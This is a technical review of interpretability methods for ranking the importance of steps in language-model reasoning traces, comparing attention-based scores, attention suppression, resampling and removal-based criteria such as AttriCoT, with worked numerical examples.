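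A single attention sink could raise a whole sentence's ranking. If the sink receives 5% of every later token's attention, a 29-token sentence containing it has an average weight of at least 0.05 / 29, or about 0.0017, compared with 0.00025 if attention were spread evenly over 4,000 tokens. A few isolated peaks like this also give a head high kurtosis, so the procedure for finding receiver heads might partly select heads that attend to sinks.

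Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Receiver heads are more common in the later layers of the Qwen-based model, and some of the sinks that form in the middle layers last into the later ones. Wong and colleagues also found that these sinks get stronger with extensive training on reasoning data, and the top receiver-head scores were higher in the Qwen reasoning model than in its base model. But Wong's group did not find such sinks in Llama 3.1, and Bogdan and colleagues saw neither receiver-head pattern in their Llama model.

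But sinks can't be the whole explanation. The Llama model has receiver heads too, and in both models planning sentences score higher than computation sentences. There is no obvious reason why meaningless tokens would produce that pattern. Wong and colleagues did not look at receiver heads. A direct test would be to leave out the sink tokens and see whether the ranking of sentences changes. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends this kind of filtering for any analysis that uses attention weights, whether or not one thinks the weights are causal.

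Sinks can also mislead a causal test. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a sink whose stored value is 0, and 0.4 on other tokens whose values average 1. Its output is 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.4. If the software blocks the sentence that contains the sink, the other weights grow until they sum to 1, and the output rises from 0.4 to 1 even though the blocked sentence contributed nothing to it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar tension for the first token. Many heads that attend to it seem redundant, but removing the token can substantially damage a model that relies on it.

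### A sentence's position

A sentence's attention score also depends on where it is in the trace. Bogdan and colleagues describe two effects that work in opposite directions.

Later sentences compete with more sentences for attention. In an example from the paper, two sentences attract attention by sentence 20 and get half each, while ten do by sentence 100 and get a tenth each. Suppose the trace has 120 sentences and one more sentence starts to attract attention every ten. Sentence 20 gets 1/2 of the attention at first, then 1/3, and so on down to 1/11, which averages 0.20. Sentence 100 gets 1/10 and then 1/11, which averages 0.10. Sentence 100 therefore scores about half as high as sentence 20, even though both attract attention equally strongly.

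Tokens attend more to nearby text, which raises the attention scores of later sentences. In a reasoning trace of about 120 sentences, sentence 100 is never more than about 20 sentences away from the text that follows it, while sentence 20 can be 100 away.

Dangal and Shakya found that in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and a Llama model with about a billion parameters, attention at a distance of 50 tokens was 79% to 90% lower than at 5 tokens. By 80 tokens it had barely fallen further. The receiver-head score leaves out the nearest four sentences, about 116 tokens in an average trace, so it should avoid this steep drop. If so, competition would probably matter more than closeness, and the score would favour early sentences. But Dangal and Shakya averaged over all heads and measured only up to 95 tokens, and receiver heads in long traces may behave differently.

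Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why the two effects should cancel out. Dividing each weight by what it would be if attention were spread evenly would remove much of the effect of competition, but not the effect of closeness. For example, a weight of 0.001 is average for a token with 1,000 tokens before it, but four times the average for a token with 4,000.

### Averages can hide the decisive tokens

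The receiver-head score averages over every pair of tokens in two sentences, which can hide a strong link between two particular tokens. Suppose each sentence has 29 tokens, and one token in the later sentence puts a weight of 0.3 on a digit in the earlier one. If all the other weights are close to zero, the average is 0.3 / 841, or about 0.0004. Another earlier sentence would score more than twice as high if every token in the later sentence put a weight of just 0.001 on each of its tokens, though attention that weak may be useless.

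Averaging over heads can also give a low score to a sentence that one head attends to strongly. If one of 64 heads gives a sentence an attention weight of 0.05 and the others give it 0.001, its average score is about 0.0018. It then ranks below a sentence that gets 0.002 from every head.

Both kinds of averaging are most misleading when a few tokens or heads have most of the causal effect. *From Reasoning to Answer* offers some evidence that this happens with tokens, since changing the model's activity at key reasoning tokens could flip the answer. The evidence for heads is stronger. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model multiple-choice puzzles about patterns of symbols. When they removed the 125 heads with the largest causal effects, 2.4% of the total, accuracy fell from 71.5% to below the 25% expected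 from guessing.

These puzzles were short, and a long trace may involve more heads. Researchers could score each sentence by its largest attention weight instead of its average, which would keep the link to the digit. But the largest weights often belong to attention sinks, so researchers would have to remove the sinks first.

### Attention to a later copy

An attention head can get information from any earlier sentence that states it. In the base-16 trace, the model first obtains 419,430 in sentence 32 and repeats it in sentences 33, 35, 39, 40, 58 and 60. When the model compares this number with 524,288 in sentence 62, it can read the number from any of those seven sentences. Sentence 32 may therefore get little attention from sentence 62, even though the model finished calculating the number there.

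Something similar may explain why receiver heads highlight sentence 20 of this trace while resampling highlights sentence 13. Sentence 13 proposes converting to decimal, sentence 15 sets up the conversion as an expansion, and sentence 20 states that the model will compute each term. Once sentences 15 and 20 are written, the model can carry out the plan without attending to sentence 13.

A token's internal representation includes information that the model collected from earlier tokens, even if the later text doesn't repeat it in words. Attention to the end of a sentence may therefore pick up something from much further back. An attention weight shows which position a head read from, but not where the information there originated.

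Fang and colleagues tested which copy of a repeated step is more useful. They grouped similar steps in traces from Qwen3-8B and kept either the first or the last step of each group. They then gave the model the shortened trace with the question and the answer, and compared its internal representation of the answer with the one from the full trace. Keeping the last copies gave a closer match. This fits their finding that repetitive steps receive about half as much attention from the answer as informative ones.

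Fang and colleagues conclude that the earlier copies are often redundant, which is reasonable for their purpose of detecting wrong answers in finished traces. But the earlier copies may still have affected the trace, because the model might never have written the later copy without the first one. Resampling the first copy would include that effect, while attention scores could attribute most of the importance to the last copy.

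### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating what attention weights explain long before reasoning models existed. In 2019 the debate was mostly about recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary of it. These models had one or two attention layers near the output, so the weights seemed to be a simple way to tell which words led to a prediction.

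Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the attention on each word with the change in the prediction when they deleted that word. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For film reviews it averaged about .30, so the scores agreed on 65% of pairs. Averages across their datasets ranged from .05 to .44. The correlation of .22 between receiver heads and resampling corresponds to agreement on roughly 57% of pairs, weaker than the film-review result that helped start the dispute.

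Their comparison of architectures supports the idea that attention weights are misleading when the information stored at a position comes from elsewhere in the text. In the recurrent networks, the average τ between attention and the prediction's sensitivity to each word ranged from .08 to .47. In simpler models that processed each word separately, it ranged from .48 to .84. Language models mix information between positions in every layer, so they should have the same problem as the recurrent networks, or a worse one.

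Jain and Wallace also showed that very different weights could produce the same prediction. One model rated a film review as negative while attending strongly to the word "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction practically unchanged. They therefore argued that highlighting "waste" as the reason was misleading.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero and let the others grow, much as attention suppression does. In the models they discuss in most detail, this left the predicted category unchanged for more than 80% of documents, although the attention typically covered ten or fewer sentences. They then removed items in order of attention until the prediction changed. This usually took fewer removals than a random order but often more than an order based on sensitivity. They concluded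 that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer one explanation among several, so another explanation doesn't refute it. On some of the datasets, a model that weighted every word equally did almost as well as the original, which makes those datasets a poor test of attention.

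They also found evidence that the weights are informative. They took the attention weights from the original model and fixed them in a simpler model that saw each word in isolation. On a task of identifying diabetes from hospital records, the simpler model scored 0.75 with these weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself, 0.50 with weights from a model they had trained to attend differently, and 0.40 when it weighted all words equally.

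For ranking reasoning steps, the correlations matter more than the alternative weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found the earlier paper's correlation results convincing. To be useful as a shortlist, attention must put the steps with large effects near the top, even if it isn't the only possible explanation. The 2019 results already suggested that it would do so unreliably.

Later research has mostly settled on a middle position. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), attention provides a partial signal that researchers can use to form hypotheses, but they need interventions to find out which patterns drive behaviour.

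Dangal and Shakya tried such an intervention on language models. They made every head attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they thought might help carry information through the text. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24% in the models for which they give figures. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model, and may have got worse in a larger Llama model. In OPT-1.3B, the effects were mixed and came to about zero overall. They conclude that these tokens matter because of the information stored at them, not because of how much attention they get.

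This is decent evidence that more attention doesn't automatically mean more influence, but it has gaps. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, while the tests that showed no benefit used distances of 40 to 90 tokens. They ran the Llama tests with only two random seeds. A model might also gain nothing from extra attention to a token and still depend on the attention it already gives that token.

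### What removing heads can establish

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether receiver heads matter by disabling them. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7% for receiver heads and to 37.3% for a comparison set from the same layers. With 256 heads disabled, there was no clear difference between the two conditions. The 95% intervals at 512 heads overlap (17.2% to 38.2% and 27.5% to 47.1%), but a problem-by-problem comparison shows a significant difference (p = .02). The comparison set had to come from the same layers because receiver heads are concentrated in this model's later layers, where heads might matter more or less regardless of what they attend to. In some late layers, more than half the heads counted as receiver heads, so the two conditions had to share some heads, which would, if anything, have made the difference look smaller.

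However, the published sentence scores use only the top 16, 32 or 64 heads, and disabling even the top 128 made no significant difference. The experiment therefore shows that heads with fairly high kurtosis matter somewhat more as a group, but it gives little evidence about the few heads that produce the scores.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows how easily experiments that disable attention heads can go wrong. An existing program meant to disable single heads in GPT-2 instead removed part of the layer's output after the layer had mixed all its heads together. Its ranking of heads correlated at only .06 with that of a corrected version, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

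Huang also tested whether the five most important heads for a copying task mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. A first run gave weak evidence that they did (p = .078), and a larger run gave weaker evidence (p = .274). Bogdan and colleagues report no comparable test on another task, so their receiver heads may matter for writing text in general rather than for reasoning in particular.

Even if receiver heads were essential for reasoning, the sentences they attend to might not be. Disabling a head removes everything it does, so if a head puts 5% of its attention on a high-scoring sentence and 95% elsewhere, the damage could come entirely from losing the 95%. A high-scoring sentence could also contain an attention sink, and the head would then take little information from it. An important sentence may also act through other heads, or it may influence text early in the trace that the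 model then relies on instead.

Researchers could test whether the top-scoring sentences matter because receiver heads attend to them by leaving those heads running and blocking only their attention to these sentences. If that attention is why the sentences matter, blocking it should do more damage than blocking the same heads' attention to equally many low-scoring sentences. The small follow-up that disabled receiver heads on one problem didn't settle this, since planning sentences also became more important when random heads were removed.

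Pinier and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence that a striking attention pattern can be a poor guide to what a head contributes. Their puzzles show a sequence such as AAABAAA and ask for the next symbol, here B. Many heads attend strongly to the symbol that appears only once, which is also where people tend to look. In five of the eight patterns, that symbol is the answer. The team called these "novelty heads" and removed 800 of the 5,120 heads in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

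| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.5% |
| 800 novelty heads | 63.5% |
| 800 random heads (median) | Below 50% |
| 800 heads with the largest causal effects | 0% |

To measure causal effects, the team copied a head's output from an intact puzzle into a scrambled one and checked how much more likely the right answer became. Across 17 models, removing novelty heads did less damage on average than removing random heads. But the heads with the largest causal effects also tended to attend to the unrepeated symbol in the five patterns where it was the answer. Heads with large causal effects and heads with small ones were therefore attending to the same symbol.

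Some novelty heads may do useful work that other heads can take over when the novelty heads are removed. The random heads could also come from any layer, so the location of the novelty heads could explain part of the difference. The models answered without writing a reasoning trace. Removing receiver heads did at least somewhat more damage than removing control heads from the same layers, so they are probably less dispensable than novelty heads, but that result doesn't validate the receiver heads' ranking of sentences.

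## Why blocking and resampling give different answers

An attention score can't fully agree with two causal tests that disagree with each other. Bogdan and colleagues found a correlation of only .20 between attention suppression and resampling, so a score that reproduced one ranking exactly would correlate at .20 with the other. A score that compromised between them could do much better. If two rankings of the same items correlate at r, a third can correlate with both at up to √((1 + r) / 2), which is about .77 for r = .20. Receiver-head scores correlate at .19 with suppression and .22 with resampling. Both figures are so far below the limit that the disagreement between the tests can't explain why they are low, even though the .20 describes pairs of sentences and the limit for single sentences may differ somewhat.

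The conflict between blocking and resampling matters more for deciding which test an attention score should match. Two cases with invented numbers show how each test can miss what the other detects.

### A step that works through later text

Suppose step A proposes a method and step B carries it out. With A in the trace, the model gets B right 90% of the time, and without A only 30%. The final answer is right 95% of the time after a correct B and 10% of the time otherwise, and A affects it in no other way. The accuracy is then

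with A: 0.90 · 0.95 + 0.10 · 0.10 = 0.865

without A: 0.30 · 0.95 + 0.70 · 0.10 = 0.355

A's total effect on accuracy is the difference, 0.51, which 100 rollouts would easily detect.

Blocking attention to A in a single trace leaves B's text in place. If B is correct, the chance of a right answer is still 95%, and if B is wrong, it is still 10%. With B's text fixed, A has no direct effect on the answer.

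Suppression does detect A's effect on B. At the point in B that determines whether it is correct, blocking A lowers the probability of a correct B from 0.9 to 0.3, a KL divergence of about 1.03 nats. The matrix of sentence pairs therefore includes both the link from A to B and the link from B to the answer. In this simple case, multiplying the links gives the total effect. A makes a correct B 60 points more likely, and a correct B raises accuracy by 85 points, so the total effect is 0.60 · 0.85 = 0.51, or 51 points. But KL divergences don't multiply this way, and a real trace has many overlapping chains, so a suppression matrix doesn't directly give total effects.

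Averaging the matrix into one score per step can lose a link between nearby sentences, because the average leaves out the four sentences nearest each step. For sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, the average excludes the link to sentence 15, where the conversion begins.

### A step the model would always write

In the second case, the trace states a fact once and a later calculation needs it, but the model would state the fact in every rollout. Accuracy is 92% whether rollouts start before or after the fact, so the fact's total effect is zero. Blocking the fact, however, lowers the probability of the correct number in the later calculation from 98% to 40%.

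| | Resampling the step | Blocking the step |
|---|---|---|
| Step A, which leads to B | Accuracy falls by 51 points | No change in the answer |
| The fact that the model always states | No change in the answer | The correct number becomes much less likely |

Filtering for replacements with a different meaning doesn't solve this, because the model will still state the fact a sentence or two later.

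The overdetermined sum in sentence 29 of the base-16 trace is probably a step of this kind.

The logical expressions that Du and colleagues discuss show the same conflict. In "(true and false) or (not false)", it is necessary to work out that "not false" is true, but this step has no measured effect if the model always gets the answer right. Du and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in their measure, because writing the step gave them no new information about whether the model would answer correctly.

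That is a reasonable defence for a measure of what changed the outcome, but resampling, unlike blocking, then can't rank steps on problems the model always solves. The two tests should therefore disagree more on easier problems, and on any problem where something other than the reasoning determines the answer.

Another experiment by Du and colleagues illustrates this. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 descriptions of personal conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Without a hint about the verdict, 58% of responses had at least one step that clearly changed the chance of the model's verdict by more than 10 percentage points, compared with only 15% when the prompt suggested a verdict. The sentences in the hinted responses presumably still depended on one another, so blocking would probably have found many links between them. Bogdan and colleagues used problems that their model solved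 25% to 75% of the time. That should have reduced this source of disagreement in their correlation but not removed it, since solving even a hard problem involves routine steps.

### Facts that appear more than once

Blocking a fact may do little if the trace states it somewhere else. This probably happened in the legal traces, where deleting a fact from the case description mainly affected the sentences that restated it. JeaniceK and colleagues found that some links that looked like long-range reasoning were also later restatements. Once the model has repeated that the police found 47 grams of cocaine, it can get the amount from its own text. JeaniceK and colleagues say that finding the inferences drawn from a fact would probably require masking its restatements too, which they didn't have time to try.

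Invented figures for one fact and one restatement show what a test of single sentences can miss:

| What the model can attend to | Probability of the original verdict |
|---|---|
| Both copies | 90% |
| Only the restatement | 89% |
| Only the original fact | 88% |
| Neither copy | 40% |

Blocking one copy at a time suggests that the fact is worth a point or two, when it is actually worth 50.

Resampling from just before the restatement removes that copy of the fact and any later ones, but the model can restate the fact from the case description. Blocking the restatement leaves the copies before and after it in place. Both tests may give a repeated step a low score, but for different reasons, and the scores can differ a lot when all the other copies come later.

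Removing pairs of steps is an obvious remedy, but there are a lot of pairs. One version of the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* removes each unit on its own, then removes an equal number of randomly chosen pairs. With 144 units, it would test 144 of the 10,296 possible pairs, so the chance of testing any particular fact together with its restatement is about 1.4%. The method also fits a linear model, which can't represent a case where either copy of a fact is enough, because it assigns each unit a fixed contribution.

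The clearest evidence that redundancy is common comes from *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. Its researchers changed one step of a mathematical trace at a time, in four ways:

- They deleted the step.
- They replaced it with filler of the same length, built around the phrase "Let me think".
- They replaced it with a paraphrase.
- They replaced the model's internal activity at the step with an average taken from placing the step in ten unrelated traces.

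They then asked for the answer five times and counted how often it was correct. In the vast majority of cases, none of the four changes had a meaningful effect, so the researchers removed many steps together in their main experiments.

Redundancy is a plausible explanation, but five answers are too few to detect moderate effects. If deleting a step lowered the chance of a correct answer from 95% to 80%, there would still be a 74% chance that at least four of the five answers were correct. Some of the steps may also have been useless, so deleting them would have had no effect even if no other step repeated their content.

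Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, offer a way to tell a redundant step from an unused one. They slightly alter the numbers in a step and measure how much the probability of the model's original answer falls when the model has to answer at once. They do this first with the earlier steps intact, and then with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered too. For a correct check of an earlier result, the probabilities might be:

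| | Step intact | Step altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 95% | 94% | 1 point |
| Earlier steps altered | 70% | 10% | 60 points |

The first difference suggests that the check is useless, but the second shows that the model can use it when the other sources are wrong. An unused step would show little difference in either row. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the model ignores a correct check, uses the altered numbers, and gets the wrong answer.

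They found that the two differences did not always match for the same step, so a test that leaves the rest of the trace intact would misjudge some steps. The second test also has a weakness, because a trace full of altered numbers contradicts itself and a model may handle it differently from a trace it would write.

### Shared wording and unfamiliar text

Copying can make a blocked sentence look more important than it is, which is the opposite of redundancy's effect. JeaniceK and colleagues suspected this of several long-range links. In resampling, a change of wording may not matter, because any sentence with a similar enough meaning counts as a match.

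Some copying is useful to detect when debugging a trace. In the base-16 trace, the model checks its conversion by repeating the earlier arithmetic almost word for word. If it copied the earlier results instead of recalculating them, the check is weaker evidence that the conversion is correct than it appears to be.

Paraphrasing a step can help separate the effect of its wording from the effect of its content. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important* also measured how much each of its four changes altered the model's internal activity at later steps. Deletion and filler generally had larger effects than paraphrasing, as expected if content matters. But steps that caused large changes when deleted also tended to cause large changes when paraphrased. Since a paraphrase keeps the meaning, deletion probably measures, in part, the model's sensitivity to wording or to any disturbance at that point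 in the trace.

Blocking can also give the model unfamiliar input, whereas resampling produces a continuation that the model could have written on its own.

This is a version of an older problem in feature attribution, which tries to divide the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements between methods to different definitions of an absent feature. A method can set the feature to a reference value regardless of the other features, or average over the values it is likely to take given the others. The two definitions agree only if the features are independent.

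Blocking resembles the first option and resampling is closer to the second, although resampling uses only the earlier text and then rewrites everything that follows. Since sentences in a reasoning trace depend heavily on one another, the two tests would give different results even with unlimited rollouts. Some disagreement between attribution methods is normal. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below .5, but a correlation of .20 is low even by comparison.

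It is hard to know whether unfamiliar text raises or lowers the scores. The disturbance could inflate the effect of blocking, but models may also ignore text that doesn't fit. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into reasoning about blackmail, about a quarter of those that were handwritten or taken from elsewhere had no visible effect on the surrounding text, compared with 11% of those the model had produced by resampling at that point.

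### Recovery from errors

Resampling gives the model a chance to recover. Suppose a model always solves a problem when a certain step is present, but writes a wrong total in 60% of rollouts when that step is replaced. If it later corrects three-quarters of these errors, accuracy falls by only 15 points. Blocking keeps the later text fixed, so the model can't make corrections that would reduce the effect measured at the total.

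The 15-point figure correctly measures the step's effect on the answer, while the 60-point figure is closer to how much the total depends on the step. Recovery changes the ranking because it reduces some effects more than others. A model can find an arithmetic error by repeating the sum, but it may never notice that it chose a poor method. It also has more time to correct errors made early in a trace. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that traces of more than 10,000 tokens give a model many chances to correct itself, though they didn't formally examine the role of correction.

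But models don't always recover. Macar and colleagues studied 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they took a trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the beginning of that trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the copied part got longer, and the increase was usually gradual.

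The model had no hint at that point, yet it didn't immediately correct the biased reasoning. Many slightly biased steps may be harder to correct than one obvious mistake. They are also hard to rank by resampling, because each adds only a little to the final effect.

### Predicting words and changing answers

Suppression measures changes in the next token, while counterfactual importance measures changes in the final answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* treats them as different levels of causality. Suppression concerns a specific trace that a user can read, while counterfactual importance concerns the distribution of traces the model might have written.

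Tests that prompt the model for an immediate answer measure something different from both blocking and resampling. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that scores from these tests underestimate the importance of segments where the model works to understand the problem or explores a wrong alternative.

Effects on the final answer can't explain the correlation of .20, though, because that comparison used effects on later sentences for both methods. But suppression measured whether the exact words of a later sentence became harder to predict, while resampling measured whether a similar sentence appeared anywhere in the rollout. Resampling scores can also be negative, while suppression scores don't indicate direction.

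Keeping the signs of the scores could affect the correlation a good deal. In the trace about page numbers, sentence 39 makes sentence 83 less likely by 0.22. That is a sizeable influence, but a ranking by signed score would put this pair near the bottom, below pairs with no connection. Bogdan and colleagues describe removing the signs before they compared resampling with receiver heads, but they don't mention doing so for the comparison with suppression. If they kept the signs, that choice explains some of the disagreement, and recalculating the correlation with absolute values would show how much.

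### Does the agreement at short range fit?

Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the correlation is higher for nearby sentences, at .34, because resampling tracks direct effects better there. This makes sense, because there is little text in between through which one step could affect another indirectly.

If indirect effects were the main reason for the disagreement, the correlation should be highest for adjacent sentences, which have no text between them, and decline steadily with distance. The published correlation of .34 combines distances of one to four sentences, so it can't show such a decline. But .34 is low for sentences this close together, which suggests that indirect effects don't explain all of the disagreement. Noise, differences in what the tests measure, and steps that the model would write anyway probably account for much of it.

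The tendency of both methods to give closer pairs higher scores could also account for the whole rise from .20 to .34. Suppose that pairs the same distance apart correlate at only .20, and that distance accounts for 18% of the variation in both scores. The correlation for all the nearby pairs together would then be about

0.18 + 0.82 · 0.20 = 0.34.

In a trace of 144 sentences, only 566 of the 10,296 pairs are fewer than five sentences apart. The overall .20 therefore mostly reflects distant pairs, for which an extra sentence of distance probably matters much less.

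Noise could also make the correlation higher for nearby pairs. Nearby effects are probably larger, while the sampling error in a resampling score stays about the same, so scores for nearby pairs should be more reliable. If the true correlation were .50 at every distance and suppression had no random error, resampling scores with a reliability of .16 would give an observed correlation of .20, and scores with a reliability of .46 would give .34. The long-range correlation could therefore be low mainly because 100 rollouts are too few to rank small effects.

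A modified version of resampling could separate these explanations. Researchers would replace a step with one of the model's own alternatives, keep the original text between that step and a later sentence, and have the model regenerate only the later sentence. This would measure a direct effect in the same way that ordinary resampling measures a total effect. If the direct-versus-total account is right, the results should match ordinary resampling closely for neighbouring sentences and less closely as the distance grows, even with enough rollouts to make noise negligible.

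## Which scores predict what happens when steps are removed

A correlation of .2 shows that two scores disagree, but not which one better identifies the steps that matter. To find out, researchers need a criterion independent of both scores, and they usually use the effect of removing steps. They can remove the steps a score ranks highest and measure the damage, or remove the lowest-ranked steps and check that little changes. A score could easily pass one test and fail the other. The first test matters more to someone debugging a trace, and the second to someone shortening one. Removing one step seldom changes the answer, so most of these tests remove many together.

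### Perturbation curves

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tests rankings with perturbation curves. The researchers choose a target, such as a later step or part of the final answer, and use a score to rank everything before it. They remove the top-ranked step, then the top two, and so on, and measure each time how probable the target's original words still are. If ℓ(k) is the average log probability of the target's tokens after removing the top k steps, the curve shows the fall

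D(k) = ℓ(0) - ℓ(k).

Suppose a target has 20 steps before it, and two scores produce these invented curves:

| Steps removed | Fall, using score A | Fall, using score B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (5%) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 (10%) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 (15%) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 (20%) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both scores may have ranked the same four steps highest, but score A ranked the most influential ones first. The area under the curve reflects this difference. It is 13.5 for A and 8.0 for B when the share of removed steps is given in percent. The area depends on the scale of the axes, so only comparisons on the same model and dataset are very informative.

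The researchers stop at 20% of the earlier steps and average the curves over all the targets in a trace. Their steps are passages separated by blank lines and can be longer than a sentence. The rankings also include the parts of the question, so a method can gain area by picking out the right part of the question even if it ranks the reasoning steps poorly.

Drawing the curves takes more computation than producing the scores. For a question with 5 parts and an output of 100 steps, drawing them takes about 1,100 forward passes, while removing each part and step once takes 105.

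### AttriCoT

AttriCoT, the method from the same paper, deletes each step in turn and records the average log probability of every later step. Its linear model treats the log probability of a target as a constant plus the scores of all earlier steps still present.

If a target's average log probability is -0.4 with the full text, -1.0 without step 3 and -0.5 without step 7, then step 3 scores 0.6 and step 7 scores 0.1. The linear model predicts -1.1 when both are missing. If the true value were -2.0, the two steps would probably be partial substitutes for each other.

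The researchers compared AttriCoT with the KL method from *Thought Anchors*, which they ran by deleting text instead of blocking attention. These are the areas on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, for two models. The Qwen model is the main one in *Thought Anchors*.

| Method | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 |
| AttriCoT with twice as many removals | 232 | 219 |
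| KL divergence without the logarithm | 196 | 182 |
| KL divergence with the logarithm | 183 | 169 |
| Asking a language model for a ranking (best version) | 136 | 154 |
| Blocking attention in one layer | 107 | 87 |

The standard errors are about 1 to 2, so these differences aren't noise. Also removing pairs of steps, as in the second row, hardly helps. AttriCoT also did better than the KL method on MATH500, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, by 12% to 16% for these two models. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, its lead was only 1% to 4%, and with a third model, Qwen3-8B, the KL method was very slightly ahead.

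The 107 in the last row comes from the one-layer form of suppression, which changes the attention weights instead of ranking steps by them. It is therefore not a result for attention scores, and a ranking by the weights could do better or worse. The 107 also makes one-layer suppression look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers tried five layers and reported the best.

The comparison has no row for raw attention weights or for a random order. Without a random order, it is unclear whether an area of 107 reflects any information about the steps. Adding a row for receiver-head scores would be fairly simple, since the traces and the code for drawing curves already exist. That row would show directly how well these scores predict the effects of removal.

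### Does the criterion favour AttriCoT?

AttriCoT's scores and the curves used to evaluate them both come from removing steps and measuring log probability. In the default version, which removes each step once and doesn't penalise large scores, a step's score is exactly the fall in log probability when only that step is removed. The first point on the curve measures the same fall, so AttriCoT always gets the highest possible value there.

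The later points are a fairer test because AttriCoT's default version never removes two steps together. For example, it may rank two copies of the same fact low, even though ranking both at the top would produce a steeper curve.

The guaranteed first point matters less on longer traces. For a target with 10 earlier steps, the curve has two points after zero, and the first accounts for two-thirds of the weight in the area. With 100 earlier steps, it accounts for about 5%. If this were the main source of AttriCoT's lead, the lead should shrink on longer traces. The lead is largest (18% to 19% for the two models in the table) on GSM8K, which has the shortest traces, and it nearly disappears on ZebraLogic, which has some of the longest. But GPQA traces are also long, and AttriCoT still leads there by 12% to 15%, so the first point can't explain the whole lead.

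KL divergence is also at a disadvantage on this test because it has no sign. The KL method may rank a distracting step near the top, and removing that step raises the target's log probability and lowers the curve. The high KL score isn't wrong, since the step is influential, but the curve rises only when removing a step lowers the target's log probability.

The gap between 231 and 196 is therefore good evidence that AttriCoT better predicts the log probability of a fixed text, but weak evidence that it better identifies the steps that matter for the answer. A step such as sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, which affects the answer mainly by changing the text that follows it, could score poorly on this criterion and still have determined the answer.

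This objection doesn't explain why blocking attention in one layer did poorly. That method also estimates changes in log probability, so the criterion should suit it.

### The smallest set of steps that is enough

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* uses a criterion closer to the final answer. The researchers look for a small set of steps that still lets the model answer correctly. They use only problems that the model solves with its reasoning and usually gets wrong without it, and they delete any step that gives away the answer by itself. They also cut the trace at the earliest point where it contains enough to reach the answer.

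The procedure then tries removing the remaining steps one at a time, from least to most important under a given ranking. A step stays out if the model still answers correctly at least four times out of five and the remaining text is still reasonably probable. A better ranking should leave fewer steps.

The order in which the procedure tries to remove steps matters because steps can substitute for one another. Suppose the model can get a number either from step 9 alone or from steps 3, 4 and 5 together. If the procedure tries step 9 first, it can remove that step but must then keep the other three. If it tries steps 3, 4 and 5 first, it can remove all three and keep only step 9.

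The researchers compared three ways of ordering the steps, using five models and two sets of mathematics problems. One is based on gradients, which measure how much the probabilities of later steps would respond to tiny changes in the numbers that represent an earlier step's tokens. Another asks a strong language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge the steps from their text. The third is random. Averaged over the five models, the remaining sets had these sizes, as a share of the shortened trace:

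| Order | HARP | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 26.2% | 24.4% |
| Random | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Language model's judgement | 38.0% | 36.9% |

In nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, the gradient-based order left a set 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points smaller than the random order did, or about two to four fewer steps in a trace of 100. The random order left a smaller set than the language model did in all ten.

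A random order does so well because the procedure checks every removal. With any ranking, it ends up with a set of steps that is hard to reduce further. Any method that removes steps and keeps only the harmless removals will therefore look good, even if its ranking is useless, unless the researchers also try a random order.

The versions also differ in more than their rankings. Before removing steps one by one, the gradient and language-model versions discard all steps that seem not to affect the outcome, while the random version skips this stage and takes longer to run. The language model may have done badly because it discarded useful substitutes at the start. Still, in AttriCoT's tests, asking a language model for a ranking also worked much less well than measuring effects, so reading the text doesn't seem to be enough to rank steps well.

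The main comparison doesn't include an attention score, but it suggests that reading a step's importance from the model's internal activity at that step could also save computation. The researchers trained small classifiers on this activity to predict whether a step would stay in the set. The classifiers were right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and at most about 60% for Gemini. Unlike attention scores, they don't need the text of later steps, because the model computes this activity before writing those steps. But the researchers left out the steps that the procedure removed one at a time, which are probably the hardest to classify.

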